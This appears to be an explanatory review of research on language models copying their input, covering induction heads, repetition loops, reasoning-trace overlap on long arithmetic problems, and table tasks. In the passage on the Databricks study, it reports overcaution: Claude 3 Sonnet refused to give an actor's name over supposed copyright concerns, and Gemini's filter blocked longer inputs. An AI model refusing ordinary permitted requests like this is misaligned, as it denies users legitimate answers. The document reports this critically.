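Two texts can share short runs of words even if neither author has seen the other's work. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compared the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens, with text that people wrote after it was completed. About 95% of the two-token runs in the newer text already occurred in the Pile, but only about 2% of the ten-token runs did. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that 69% of the three-word runs in ordinary Wikipedia test articles also appeared in a separate set of training articles.

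A prompt is tiny compared with these collections, so chance matches are much rarer. They still become more likely as the prompt gets longer, because an input of *L* tokens can contain up to *L* − *n* + 1 distinct n-grams. If the sales prompt also included the sentence "Last year West sold most", the 3-gram overlap of the answer "West sold most with 70" would rise from 0/3 to 1/3, even though the answer is the same.

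Similarly, the coverage of real news summaries rose as researchers added source articles, although the summaries stayed the same. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal*, Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and colleagues (2020) started with short summaries by Wikipedia editors, who had usually linked just one article. The researchers then searched a news archive for more articles about the same events, which brought the average to about 235 per summary. The editors had probably never read most of the added articles, so the extra matches are not evidence of copying. They occur partly because reports of one event share names and phrases.

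Longer runs of matching text are usually better evidence of copying from the input, except when the text is formulaic. Merrill and colleagues found that a model had produced a 64-token passage from a standard software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. If a prompt contained the same licence, the passage would count as copied under the 10-gram overlap measure even if the model had written it from memory.

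This matters for Fang's results because they come from *GSM-Infinite* (2025), a test in which a program builds arithmetic problems from templates. If many sentences in a problem contain the ten tokens "equals the sum of the number of red pens and", a model that describes its own calculation in the same style will match a 10-gram without transcribing anything. Template phrases like this can raise the overlap rate at any input length, and a longer input adds more names and combinations of names to match. The grounding ratio has a related weakness, because distractor text is usually much longer than the key evidence, which gives more chances for accidental matches.

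Researchers could estimate how much overlap occurs without copying by comparing each output with the input of a different problem, which the model never received, that has the same length and comes from the same templates. Fang's formula does not subtract such a baseline, so if 3-gram overlap increases with input length, part of the increase may be due to chance. The 10-gram rates, which also rose, are stronger evidence of copying.

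## Why do models start copying, and why do they continue?

Language models contain components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Once a model starts copying its input, each copied token gives these components a longer match, so the next token of the passage usually becomes more likely. It is still unclear what triggers the first few copied tokens. Researchers have proposed other causes of repetition, such as uncertainty, but they have tested these mostly on models repeating their own output.

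### How an induction head copies text

Current language models process text in layers, each typically containing several attention heads. An attention head compares the current position with earlier tokens and brings over information from those that match best. An induction head is an attention head that continues sequences that have appeared before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works with another head in an earlier layer.

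Suppose the text so far is A B C A, where each letter is a token. The two heads make B the likely next token as follows:

1. As the model reads, the head in the earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The first B now carries the information that it came after A.
2. At the second A, the induction head looks for a token that came after an A, and finds the first B.
3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises the probability that the model writes B next.

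If the model writes B, the same steps lead to C, because C carries the information that it came after B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a likely continuation is "sat on the mat". The rule works even for tokens that never appeared together in training, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

The evidence that these heads matter was strongest for small models, where the team could disable heads one at a time and measure the effect. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex as models get larger.

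Models probably learn to copy because real text is repetitive. A name or technical term that appears once in a document is likely to appear again. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, checked this in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to recur. Copying therefore helps a model predict such text during training, even if it sometimes causes problems later.

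In normal reading, copying is a small part of what attention heads do. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Heads often put much of their attention on a few tokens, such as the first one, when they have nothing useful to retrieve. Excluding this attention, about 6% of the rest went to induction and closely related copying.

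### Why each copied token makes the next one more likely

In the earlier example, the prompt begins "Photosynthesis turns light into chemical energy". If the model's answer begins with "Photosynthesis", an induction head will promote "turns", but only one word matches so far, and a normal answer could just as well continue with "is". Once the answer reads "Photosynthesis turns light", three words in a row match the prompt, and "into" becomes a much stronger candidate.

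Oskin found that Mistral-7B attends more to earlier passages that match more of the most recent tokens. Compared with a passage that matched only the last token, one that matched the last two received a little over twice as much attention, and one that matched the last three received about three and a half times as much.

This strengthening matters because a long copy requires the model to choose the copied token every time. If each token had a 90% chance of continuing the copy, the chance of copying 50 tokens in a row would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token, it would be about 61%, and at 99.9%, about 95%.

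The number of earlier copies also affects how likely a model is to repeat a sentence. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed a model the same sentence repeatedly and recorded the probability of each token. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probabilities rose with further repetitions until they levelled off, and they rose faster for sentences that the model had initially assigned a high probability. Text that a model writes at temperature zero tends to have a high probability under that model, which makes it especially easy to repeat.

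Yan and colleagues found the same effect in larger models. When they repeated "Answer is A" in the input of LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The effect also appeared with sentences made of random words, and even with otherwise random sentences that shared only two tokens. When those two tokens were adjacent, the probability of the repeated token rose from about 0 to 0.4 within a few repetitions.

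When a model echoes a prompt that contains no repetition, it has only one earlier copy to follow, so only the growing match with that copy reinforces the copying. In a loop, every round also adds another copy, which may be why loops can go on for thousands of tokens. The experiments with repeated sentences therefore explain self-repetition better than they explain a single copy of the input.

### Four experiments on prompt echoes

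Okulska and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause prompt echoes, using six small open models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. They had two sets of 384 echo-prone prompts, with 64 from each model in each set. Dataset A contained the short standalone texts that the team had screened for copying, and Dataset B contained the assistant-style remarks. For comparison, Dataset C contained 128 standalone texts that had produced no echoes in trial answers.

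The table shows the main results as echo rates, counting full and partial echoes together.

| Model | Dataset B, temperature 1 | Dataset B, temperature 0 | Dataset C, first five tokens forced | Datasets A and B, no heads disabled | Eight copying heads disabled | Sixteen random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.01% | 0.52% | 39.8% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.13% | 3.65% | 20.2% | 0.62% | 0.05% | 0.28% |
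| Gemma 3n E4B | 8.95% | 9.11% | 39.9% | 4.97% | 0.01% | 4.65% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.27% | 1.56% | 7.7% | 0.71% | 0.01% | 0.56% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.29% | 1.56% | 7.9% | 0.35% | 0.04% | 0.35% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.27% | 12.50% | 26.1% | 1.97% | 0.07% | 1.47% |

**Temperature.** The first experiment measured how often the models echoed prompts from Datasets A and B at different temperatures. SmolLM2's rate rose the most as the temperature fell, from 2.27% at temperature 1 to 12.50% at temperature zero on Dataset B. The small percentages at temperature zero are uncertain because the models answered each prompt only once, compared with 20 times at temperature 1. Qwen's 0.52%, for example, represents two echoed prompts.

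Lower temperatures also made SmolLM2's echoes more complete. At temperature 1, about a fifth of its echoes on Dataset B reproduced the whole prompt, compared with more than nine in ten at temperature 0. This fits the arithmetic above, because each random choice is another chance for the model to stop copying.

The second experiment tested whether the models might be reciting prompts they had seen in training. The researchers searched public instruction-training data for the first five words of each prompt. For OLMo, 32.63% of the prompts that led to echoing had a match, compared with 9.38% of the others. The difference was smaller for SmolLM (26.33% compared with 17.97%).

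Okulska and colleagues conclude that memorised text contributes to echoing but does not explain it well. Even the contribution is uncertain, because a five-word match can be a stock phrase, and they describe their own test as weak. Many of the echoing prompts were also assistant-style remarks, whereas the comparison prompts were standalone texts. Instruction-training data consist largely of assistants' answers, so such remarks would probably match the data more often even if memorisation played no part in echoing.

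In the third experiment, the researchers forced each answer to begin with the first two, three or five tokens of the prompt, then let the model continue freely. They used Dataset C, whose prompts they had chosen for not producing echoes. Gemma's answers became echoes 16.1% of the time with two forced tokens, 31.0% with three and 39.9% with five.

The clearest evidence that starting and continuing are different problems comes from Qwen. It almost never echoed on its own, but it continued forced openings about as often as Gemma did. The two OLMo models continued much less often, in just under 8% of cases, but compressed versions of them, which store their numbers less precisely, continued in more than 20%.

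These rates may overstate how much copying the models did themselves. An answer to a 24-token prompt needs only ten matching tokens to count as a partial echo, and if the forced tokens are included, the researchers supplied half of those ten. Even so, every model stopped copying early enough to avoid an echo in at least 60% of its answers, so a copied opening makes an echo much more likely but not inevitable.

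**Disabled heads.** The fourth experiment tested the mechanism most directly. The researchers ranked each model's attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads on repeated random text, then disabled the top eight or sixteen by setting their output to zero. With eight disabled, Gemma's echoes fell from 764 in 15,360 answers to one. Disabling sixteen random heads instead left 715 echoes.

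The comparison is less clear for some of the other models. Disabling random heads cut Llama's echoes from 96 to 43, which suggests that general damage can also reduce echoing. But disabling eight copying heads reduced the echoes to seven, and in all six models, disabling copying heads had a much larger effect than disabling twice as many random heads.

A model that no longer copies its prompt word for word may still paraphrase it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models also have induction heads that copy the meaning of whole words instead of individual tokens. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and had it copy a sentence, the model paraphrased it. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped "not without pleasure". Models with these heads disabled could still copy lists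 of English words, but not lists of nonsense tokens.

The fourth experiment is strong evidence that verbatim echoes depend on copying heads. It does not show that the altered models gave useful answers instead, because the team measured only their echo rates, and Okulska's rule would not count a paraphrase as an echo.

The results also come from small models and short English prompts, and Okulska and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to larger models or long inputs. Induction heads alone give no reason to expect more copying in longer inputs. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters became worse at predicting a repeated random sequence as the distance to the first copy grew. So the increase in copying that Fang and colleagues found in longer inputs may have another cause, such as models failing to pick out the relevant facts.

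### What starts an echo?

Okulska's third experiment can't show why models start copying, because the researchers supplied the first tokens of the answer. Before a model begins its answer, there is no answer text that could match the prompt. The team suggests that future work should isolate how copying starts.

Copying may start by coincidence. Dataset B consists of remarks that an assistant might make, and models are trained to answer as an assistant. If the prompt begins with "You're welcome!", a model may well begin its reply with the same words, even if no component has copied them. The induction heads can then match those words to the prompt and copy what follows. This would explain why most models echoed Dataset B more often than Dataset A at temperature zero, although nobody had screened Dataset B for echoing.

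The chat format could also supply a first match. Chat software usually puts a marker, then the speaker's name, before each turn, so the prompt and the answer both follow a marker. An induction head might match the second marker to the first and promote the opening word of the prompt. But the markers are the same for every prompt, so they could not by themselves explain why some prompts produce echoes and most do not.

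Both ideas are guesses that the experiments did not test. To test the first, researchers could compare the opening words of answers to prompts that models often repeat and to similar prompts that begin differently. To test the second, they could change the marker before the user's turn and see whether the model becomes less likely to start its answer with the prompt's first word.

Whatever triggers copying, other parts of the model usually prevent an echo. Okulska and colleagues cite earlier research on attention heads that weaken copying. An echo may occur when these heads have too little effect, or when no other reply is much more likely than the first words of the prompt.

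### Does uncertainty make models repeat themselves?

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue. They asked models to list more items than there were right answers, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. A typical list from the largest Pythia model began with correct items, continued with fabricated ones, and ended with repeats of earlier items.

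Smaller Pythia models tended to repeat items, while larger ones fabricated more. When the prompt did not specify how many items to give, repeated items still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as models got larger, and fabrications rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Raising the temperature also replaced some repetitions with fabrications.

All of this is self-repetition, since the model repeated items from its own list. Ivgi and colleagues leave agreement with text in the prompt to future work. Their idea could still apply when a model echoes its prompt, because a remark without a request gives the model little indication of what to write. But the model would then lack an instruction rather than a fact, so their results do not establish whether the idea applies.

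*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) found that whether a model gives repeated tokens low probabilities depends on how the repetition begins. One might expect low probabilities if uncertainty causes repetition. Mahaut and Franzon gave a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary texts, ran it at temperature zero, and got repetition in 82% of cases. They then gave the model each repeated passage twice in a row as a new prompt. The model continued both the original and the new prompts with the same repeated text.

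However, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start only when repetition arose naturally. When the prompt itself contained the repetition, the probability was low at first and rose quickly after the second copy. The two cases also relied partly on different attention heads. One head that strongly supported natural repetition worked against it when the repetition was already in the prompt.

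Two other heads contributed in both cases, but in natural repetition they reached full strength only after the model had repeated itself. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one process may start a loop and ordinary copying may then take over. In their natural condition, the model repeats its own output. The prompted condition also involves copying from the input, but a passage that appears twice in a row is an unusually strong cue to repeat it.

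These findings need not contradict the idea that repetition is a fallback. Ivgi and colleagues point out that a model can lack a fact and still give its next token a very high probability once it has started repeating itself. They created uncertainty by asking for facts that did not exist, rather than inferring it from low token probabilities.

Getting stuck on a problem may also cause loops in reasoning traces. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that models usually start looping after they get stuck, and that they repeat ideas before they repeat exact wording. Checking only for repeated n-grams would therefore catch the problem late. Pipis and colleagues found that some reasoning models looped heavily even though versions trained only to follow instructions barely did, and that larger models in the same family looped less. Both studies concern self-repetition, so whether getting stuck also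 leads models to copy their input remains an open question.

### Internal signs of repetition

Some researchers look inside models for activity that accompanies repetition. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Only a few features are active at once, so each is easier to link to a kind of text or behaviour.

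To find features linked to endless loops, the team compared the first and last occurrences of the same token in repetitive outputs. Some features were much more active at the last occurrence. Strengthening them made normal answers repetitive, and weakening them reduced repetition in answers that tended to loop, so these features probably help cause the loops. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) had already reported similar effects in three other models with up to 8 billion parameters.

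In Qwen3-8B, the same features were also highly active when the model repeated a question at the user's request and when it restated the options of a multiple-choice question before discussing them. The Qwen team had expected harmless repetition to involve different features. Both cases involve copying from the input, so *Qwen-Scope* provides a rare direct link between input copying and self-repetition. The team concluded that simply suppressing the features in training could harm useful repetition. However, the report illustrates the overlap with two examples and does not test whether weakening the features would stop a model from echoing its prompt.

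Induction heads are unlikely to be the whole explanation for loops. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers where induction heads are most common with the layers containing neurons (small units that make up a model) linked to repetition. The layers partly overlapped in Gemma-2B but did not match strongly in the Pythia and LLaMA models.

In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs of self-repetition. They mostly studied models that accept images as well as text, and provoked loops with specially designed images and prompts. Their method located changes linked to uncontrolled repetition in the first four layers. For normal answers, it pointed to layers 9 to 18, and answers with legitimate repetition looked much like other normal answers.

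The Qwen team measured something different, so the overlap it found may not conflict with this result. Both teams could be right if loops start differently from useful repetition and later rely on the same features. The early signal may also partly reflect the attacks. In one test, Zhang's team compared prompts that differed only in a suffix designed to cause loops. Replacing selected first-layer activity with values from the normal run stopped the repetition in 80% of cases, compared with 40% when the team replaced the same amount of randomly chosen activity. Adding the difference to normal runs disrupted the answers but did not make them repetitive, so the early signal contributes to these loops but is not enough to cause one.

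## Does copying increase as the input gets longer?

In the most direct test so far, Fang and colleagues gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Copying, measured as the share of the reasoning trace that matched the input, increased with length in all seven. But the problems all came from one artificial test. On other tasks, copying became more common with length in some models and less common in others. When the extra text was plainly irrelevant, models mostly ignored it.

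### Seven models on one arithmetic task

The test was *GSM-Infinite*, in which a program writes a chain of statements about quantities and surrounds it with similar statements that do not matter. An invented example shows the principle:

> The number of lions in Oak Zoo equals 3. The number of wolves in Oak Zoo equals twice the number of lions in Oak Zoo. The number of bears in Pine Zoo equals 4 more than the number of wolves in Oak Zoo. How many wolves are in Oak Zoo?

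The first two statements are the key evidence and give the answer, 6. The third is distractor text, because it mentions the wolves but does not help count them. The program connects most distractors to the real problem in this way, so they look much like the key evidence. In Fang's experiment, each problem took 10 to 20 steps, with the relevant statements scattered across the input.

With inputs of 8,000 tokens, 3-gram overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. At 64,000 tokens, Claude's overlap had risen to 29.7%. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, it rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. The other four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) also copied more as the inputs grew.

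Chance matches probably account for part of the rise, but the models also copied long passages. At 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-token windows in Qwen3.5-9B's traces matched the input.

The overlap rate can also rise without models becoming less selective. Suppose a model always copies a quarter of its input and adds 5,000 tokens of its own calculations. Given 8,000 tokens, it would copy 2,000, which is 29% of its output. Given 64,000 tokens, it would copy 16,000, or 76% of its output. Whatever the cause, the extra copying would make users wait longer and, if they pay by the token, pay more.

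### Heavy copying and wrong answers

To find out whether copying went along with failure, Fang and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3.2's responses to the 64,000-token problems and grouped them by 10-gram overlap. This table adds up their results across problems of different difficulty:

| 10-gram overlap | Responses | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 208 | 115 | 55% |
| 20% to just under 40% | 721 | 462 | 64% |
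| 40% to just under 60% | 105 | 12 | 11% |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0 | 0% |

Traces with less than 40% overlap averaged around 21,000 tokens, while those with the heaviest copying averaged more than 58,000, nearly as long as the input.

The drop in accuracy at 40% is far too large to be due to chance. The further drop from 11% to 0% is less certain because it depends on only 16 responses. If the true accuracy in that group were also 11%, all 16 would be wrong about one time in seven. Moderate copying was also associated with somewhat better results than light copying, so a lower overlap rate does not always mean better results.

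Heavy copying was too rare to explain most of DeepSeek's failures. Of its 461 wrong answers, 352 had an overlap below 40%. If the 121 responses with an overlap of 40% or more had been right as often as the rest, overall accuracy would have risen only from 56% to 62%.

In the six other models, accuracy also fell as overlap rose. Their traces got longer too, except for Claude's.

One possible explanation is that hard problems cause both copying and wrong answers. Fang and colleagues checked this by comparing responses to problems that required the same number of steps. Combining their four overlap groups into two gives these results:

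| Steps | Correct with overlap below 40% | Correct with overlap of 40% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 321 of 476 (67%) | 3 of 52 (6%) |
| 15 | 42 of 77 (55%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 16 | 50 of 78 (64%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| 17 | 34 of 76 (45%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| 18 | 48 of 74 (65%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| 19 | 43 of 75 (57%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| 20 | 39 of 73 (53%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

In every row, accuracy was low when copying was heavy, so the number of steps cannot explain the link. The exact percentages on the right are unreliable, because one more correct answer in the 16-step row would double its accuracy.

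The number of steps also doesn't fully measure difficulty. In tests with *GSM-Infinite*, models did better when they could add up given quantities to reach a total than when they had to work backwards from the total. Two ten-step problems may therefore differ in difficulty, and this comparison doesn't account for that.

### What the models copied

Fang's team suspected that what a model copies matters more than how much it copies. They tested this with the grounding ratio, which is the output's overlap with the key evidence divided by its overlap with the distractor text.

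DeepSeek's correct responses had markedly higher ratios than its wrong ones. The correct responses contained more text from the key evidence and less from the distractors. The median ratio was also higher for correct responses in five of the six other models, and Claude was again the exception.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the root cause of repetitive copying is insufficient grounding, meaning that models copy indiscriminately because they fail to tell the relevant statements from the rest. The results fit this explanation but also fit a simpler one. A model that has found the right chain of quantities will naturally write down the statements in that chain. Its grounding ratio would then be high because it was solving the problem, and the ratio would do little to explain why other attempts failed.

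The ratio is also imprecise on this task because the key evidence and the distractor text can share long phrases. In the zoo example, both contain "the number of wolves in Oak Zoo". The published formula counts such a phrase towards both overlaps, which pushes the ratio towards 1 and can hide some of the difference between selective and indiscriminate copying.

Distractors that resemble the evidence also make selection unusually hard. *GSM-Infinite* demonstrated this with a search tool that picks out the passages closest in meaning to the question. On a *RULER* task that involves tracing which variables share a value, Llama-3.1-70B scored 100% when it read the whole input of 8,192 tokens, and still scored 98.4% when it could search repeatedly but retrieve only 2,048 tokens. On the arithmetic problems, the search tool could not tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and the model did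 much better when it read everything.

A model facing such a problem may have to go through many statements to find the relevant ones. Copying them out is a clumsy way to do that, but not obviously an unreasonable one. In many ordinary documents, most of the irrelevant text is easy to recognize, so the same model might copy less.

Fang's team also measured copying on two other tests, but only for one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, its 3-gram overlap was 36.9% on RULER and 24.9% on LongBench-v2, which consists of questions about long real-world texts. Copying is therefore not confined to the arithmetic problems, but the team did not separate these results by length, so they don't show whether copying increases with length on other tasks.

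### Does copying cause the failures?

Copying could cause wrong answers by using up the available tokens and filling the trace with irrelevant statements. Or the model might first fail to find the answer, then copy the input statement by statement as it searches for something it missed. Either would produce long traces with a lot of copied text and few correct answers.

A model can also get stuck without copying, as in a second case that Fang and colleagues describe. A Qwen3.5 model had to decide which of four statements about two research papers was correct. It identified the right one early, went back over the same evidence 15 times, and chose a wrong one after 14,855 tokens. The trace contained no repetitive copying. The model expressed doubt in short remarks such as "Wait, look at Choice A again". In an arithmetic problem made up of short statements, rechecking the evidence might well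 mean writing the statements out again.

Token limits make the link between copying and failure look stronger. For Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, most responses with heavy copying ran out of tokens, and a response without an answer counts as wrong whatever the trace contains. Some of these traces may also have repeated copied text in a loop, which the overlap rate does not distinguish from one long copy.

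Researchers could control for difficulty more fully by having a model attempt each problem many times and comparing its attempts at the same problem. That would not show whether copying or getting stuck came first. To find out, they could cut off a trace just before the copying starts, have the model continue without letting it reproduce long runs of the input, and see whether it solves the problem more often. Fang's team did not run this experiment, but they trained models with a reward based on their diagnosis, which is a more direct test than the correlations.

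### Were Claude's reasoning traces complete?

Claude Opus 4.5 copied the least of the seven models. In 94% of its responses to the 64,000-token problems, less than 20% of the ten-token windows matched the input. Fang and colleagues suggest that the most advanced models may be able to prevent copying from lengthening their reasoning traces. Another possible explanation is that the researchers saw summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

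According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer guide, the reasoning text customers receive is always a summary written by a different model. The guide covers Opus 4.5, and an older Anthropic page, *Extended thinking*, describes Claude 4 models similarly. For Opus 4.5 and other models of its time, the first few lines of this text are more detailed than the rest.

Anthropic's technical reports describe a milder form of the practice. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a smaller model summarises a trace only beyond a certain length, and customers see the vast majority of traces in full. Developers could also ask for access to complete traces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 refers to this explanation.

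These accounts conflict, but both suggest that summaries affected Fang's results. Even under the milder account, long traces are summarised, and these problems produce long traces. DeepSeek's averaged about 21,000 tokens even without heavy copying. The researchers say the traces of all seven models can be inspected directly, but do not mention special access to Claude's.

A summary would leave out most of the copied text. Thousands of tokens of transcribed statements might become "I went through the animals in each zoo", which has almost no overlap with the input. The summary's length would also be a misleading measure of the reasoning's length. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, so the billed token count does not match the visible one. If Fang's team counted the visible tokens, their finding that Claude's traces did not get longer may reflect the summaries.

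Claude's overlap rates are therefore probably too low to compare with the other models' rates. The rise from 20.0% to 29.7% is also weak evidence, because the summarising model may treat long and short traces differently.

Similar measurements on newer models would help, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Outside researchers would also be unable to tell how much recent Claude models such as Fable 5.2 copy in their reasoning, since Anthropic offers no setting that returns it in full. They could estimate the reasoning's length from the bill.

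### Older models did not all change in the same direction

Earlier studies looked mainly at copying in the answer. In *Ada-LEval*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model returned the answer from a worked example in the prompt instead of solving the real problem. In their BestAnswer task, the model reads a programming question from Stack Overflow and many possible answers, then has to pick the one the asker accepted. At 16,000 tokens, the input included around 100 wrong answers.

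The table shows how often three models gave the example's answer. The last row shows how often that answer was correct, so a perfect model would give it at that rate.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-2 | 21.5% | 40.5% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.5% | 18.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 12.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
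| Example's answer is correct | 13.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Claude-2 copied the example's answer far more often as the input grew, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 11%. GPT-4-Turbo's copying stayed close to the expected rate. GPT-3.5-Turbo stopped copying the example altogether, but its accuracy still fell from 61.5% to 2.5%, so longer inputs clearly hurt its performance in some other way.

A single model's results could also depend on the task. In a second task, the models had to put four shuffled passages from a book back in order. Claude-2 gave the example's answer in 99.5% of cases with just 2,000 tokens, so its rate could hardly increase. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate rose from 30.0% at 2,000 tokens to 73.3% at 16,000, the opposite of what happened in the first task. GPT-4-Turbo's rate fell from 25.0% to 1.0%, but by then its accuracy was no better than random guessing.

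The open models were just as inconsistent. As inputs got longer, copying on the sorting task rose from 21.6% to 88.1% in ChatGLM3-6B and fell from 96.6% to 3.1% in Vicuna-13B. A falling rate is not necessarily an improvement, because a reply with no valid answer cannot match the example's answer, and Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the models became worse at giving an answer in the required form with longer inputs.

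Hsieh and colleagues found a clearer increase in Yi-34B, which copied the worked example only when inputs were long, on both the word lists and the variable-tracing task. Two other models with long context windows, LWM and LongAlpaca, showed the same tendency, while Mixtral and others copied less often. Models that didn't copy could fail in other ways. When asked for the most common words in a long list, one Mistral model answered with words that are common in English, such as "the" and "a", without counting the words in the list.

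The Databricks study by Leng and colleagues found similar variety in a task closer to everyday use, answering short factual questions from retrieved documents. The input length ranged from 2,000 to 125,000 tokens for most models:

- Claude 3 Sonnet increasingly refused to answer because of supposed copyright concerns. When asked who played Mrs Warboys in the sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*, it replied that it could not reproduce copyrighted material, although the answer was just a name.
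- Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter blocked more of the longer inputs.
- Mixtral-8x7B often produced repeated or random text.
- DBRX often summarised the documents instead of answering once inputs exceeded 16,000 tokens. Its average accuracy across three sets of questions fell from 52.8% at 8,000 tokens to 25.5% at 32,000.

The search step had found the relevant material for all of these factual questions by 8,000 tokens, so missing documents cannot explain these failures. Leng and colleagues suspect that companies trained some behaviours, such as refusing unsafe requests, only on short inputs. Their categories did not include copying from the input, so the study cannot show whether copying increased. It does show that a model can become less reliable as inputs get longer for reasons unrelated to copying.

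### When the extra text is plainly irrelevant

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) compared how newer reasoning models performed on mathematics and science problems alone and on the same problems preceded by long, irrelevant extracts from Shakespeare's plays.

All five models in the main experiment wrote shorter traces when the input included extracts from Shakespeare as filler. On 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The largest reduction in trace length with this filler was 66%, for the open model gpt-oss-120b on a set of difficult science questions. On an easier set of mathematics problems, a few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, and longer extracts shortened them by about half.

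The researchers also read traces from a related model, Qwen3-32B, which mentioned the plays only briefly, to note that they were irrelevant. It used only 12% fewer tokens than before to reach its first possible answer but 36% fewer after that, so it had mostly cut back on checking its work.

A further experiment showed that the filler itself caused this change. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model write the next 64 again. They kept the rest of each trace the same and varied only the amount of filler in the input. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

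These results don't contradict Fang's, because Rodionov and colleagues measured trace length, not overlap with the input. But they make it unlikely that long inputs always lead to heavy copying. Both teams tested models from the Qwen3.5 family, so the type of filler is more likely than model age to explain the contrast. A model can dismiss a scene from Shakespeare in one sentence, but it has to examine a statement about wolves to find out whether it matters. A long contract with many clauses similar to the relevant one may be closer to the arithmetic problems, while a question with an unrelated novel attached may be closer to the Shakespeare test.

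Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same arithmetic problems with both kinds of filler and measuring 10-gram overlap at each length. If overlap rose only with the similar statements, the number of plausible distractors would matter more than input length.

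## What goes wrong when the input is a long table or list?

Given a long table or list, a model may list entries instead of selecting the right ones, suggest an item that the list already contains, lose its place while copying, or cite the wrong cell. No one seems to have directly measured how often a model echoes a whole table instead of answering a question about it. The evidence that tables encourage input copying therefore comes from these related failures, and in some of them the model copies too little or copies the wrong thing.

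### Why tables and lists are difficult

An invented delivery log shows the main difficulties:

| Order | City | Item | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Leeds | Lamp | Delivered |
| 1042 | Leeds | Lamp | Returned |
| 1043 | York | Lamp | Delivered |
| 1044 | Leeds | Lamp | Delivered |

The rows are nearly alike, and most values occur more than once. If a model copying this log has just written "Leeds, Lamp", the next word could be "Delivered" or "Returned". An induction head, which looks for an earlier match and promotes whatever followed it, would find three matches, not all followed by the same word. The order number determines which word is correct, but this helps only if the model uses it.

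Many questions about a table also depend on every row. To count the lamps delivered in Leeds, a model has to check all four orders, and skipping one can change the answer from 2 to 1. By comparison, one sentence of a novel may be enough to answer where a character was born. In a long table, the column headings can also be thousands of tokens away from the values they describe.

*LongTableBench* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 models on questions about tables of up to 128,000 tokens. It presented every table in seven formats, including Markdown, CSV (values separated by commas) and JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data). The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall if an answer omits correct items or includes wrong ones.

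| Model | Up to 8,000 tokens | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 128,000 tokens | Best format | Worst format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 63.3 | 54.9 | Markdown, 67.4 | JSON, 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6 | 64.4 | 49.5 | Markdown, 67.9 | JSON, 61.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.6 | 58.5 | 47.8 | Markdown, 64.1 | JSON, 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.1 | 55.3 | 44.7 | SQL, 59.0 | LaTeX, 57.3 |
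| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 29.4 | 26.0 | JSON, 36.9 | CSV, 30.6 |

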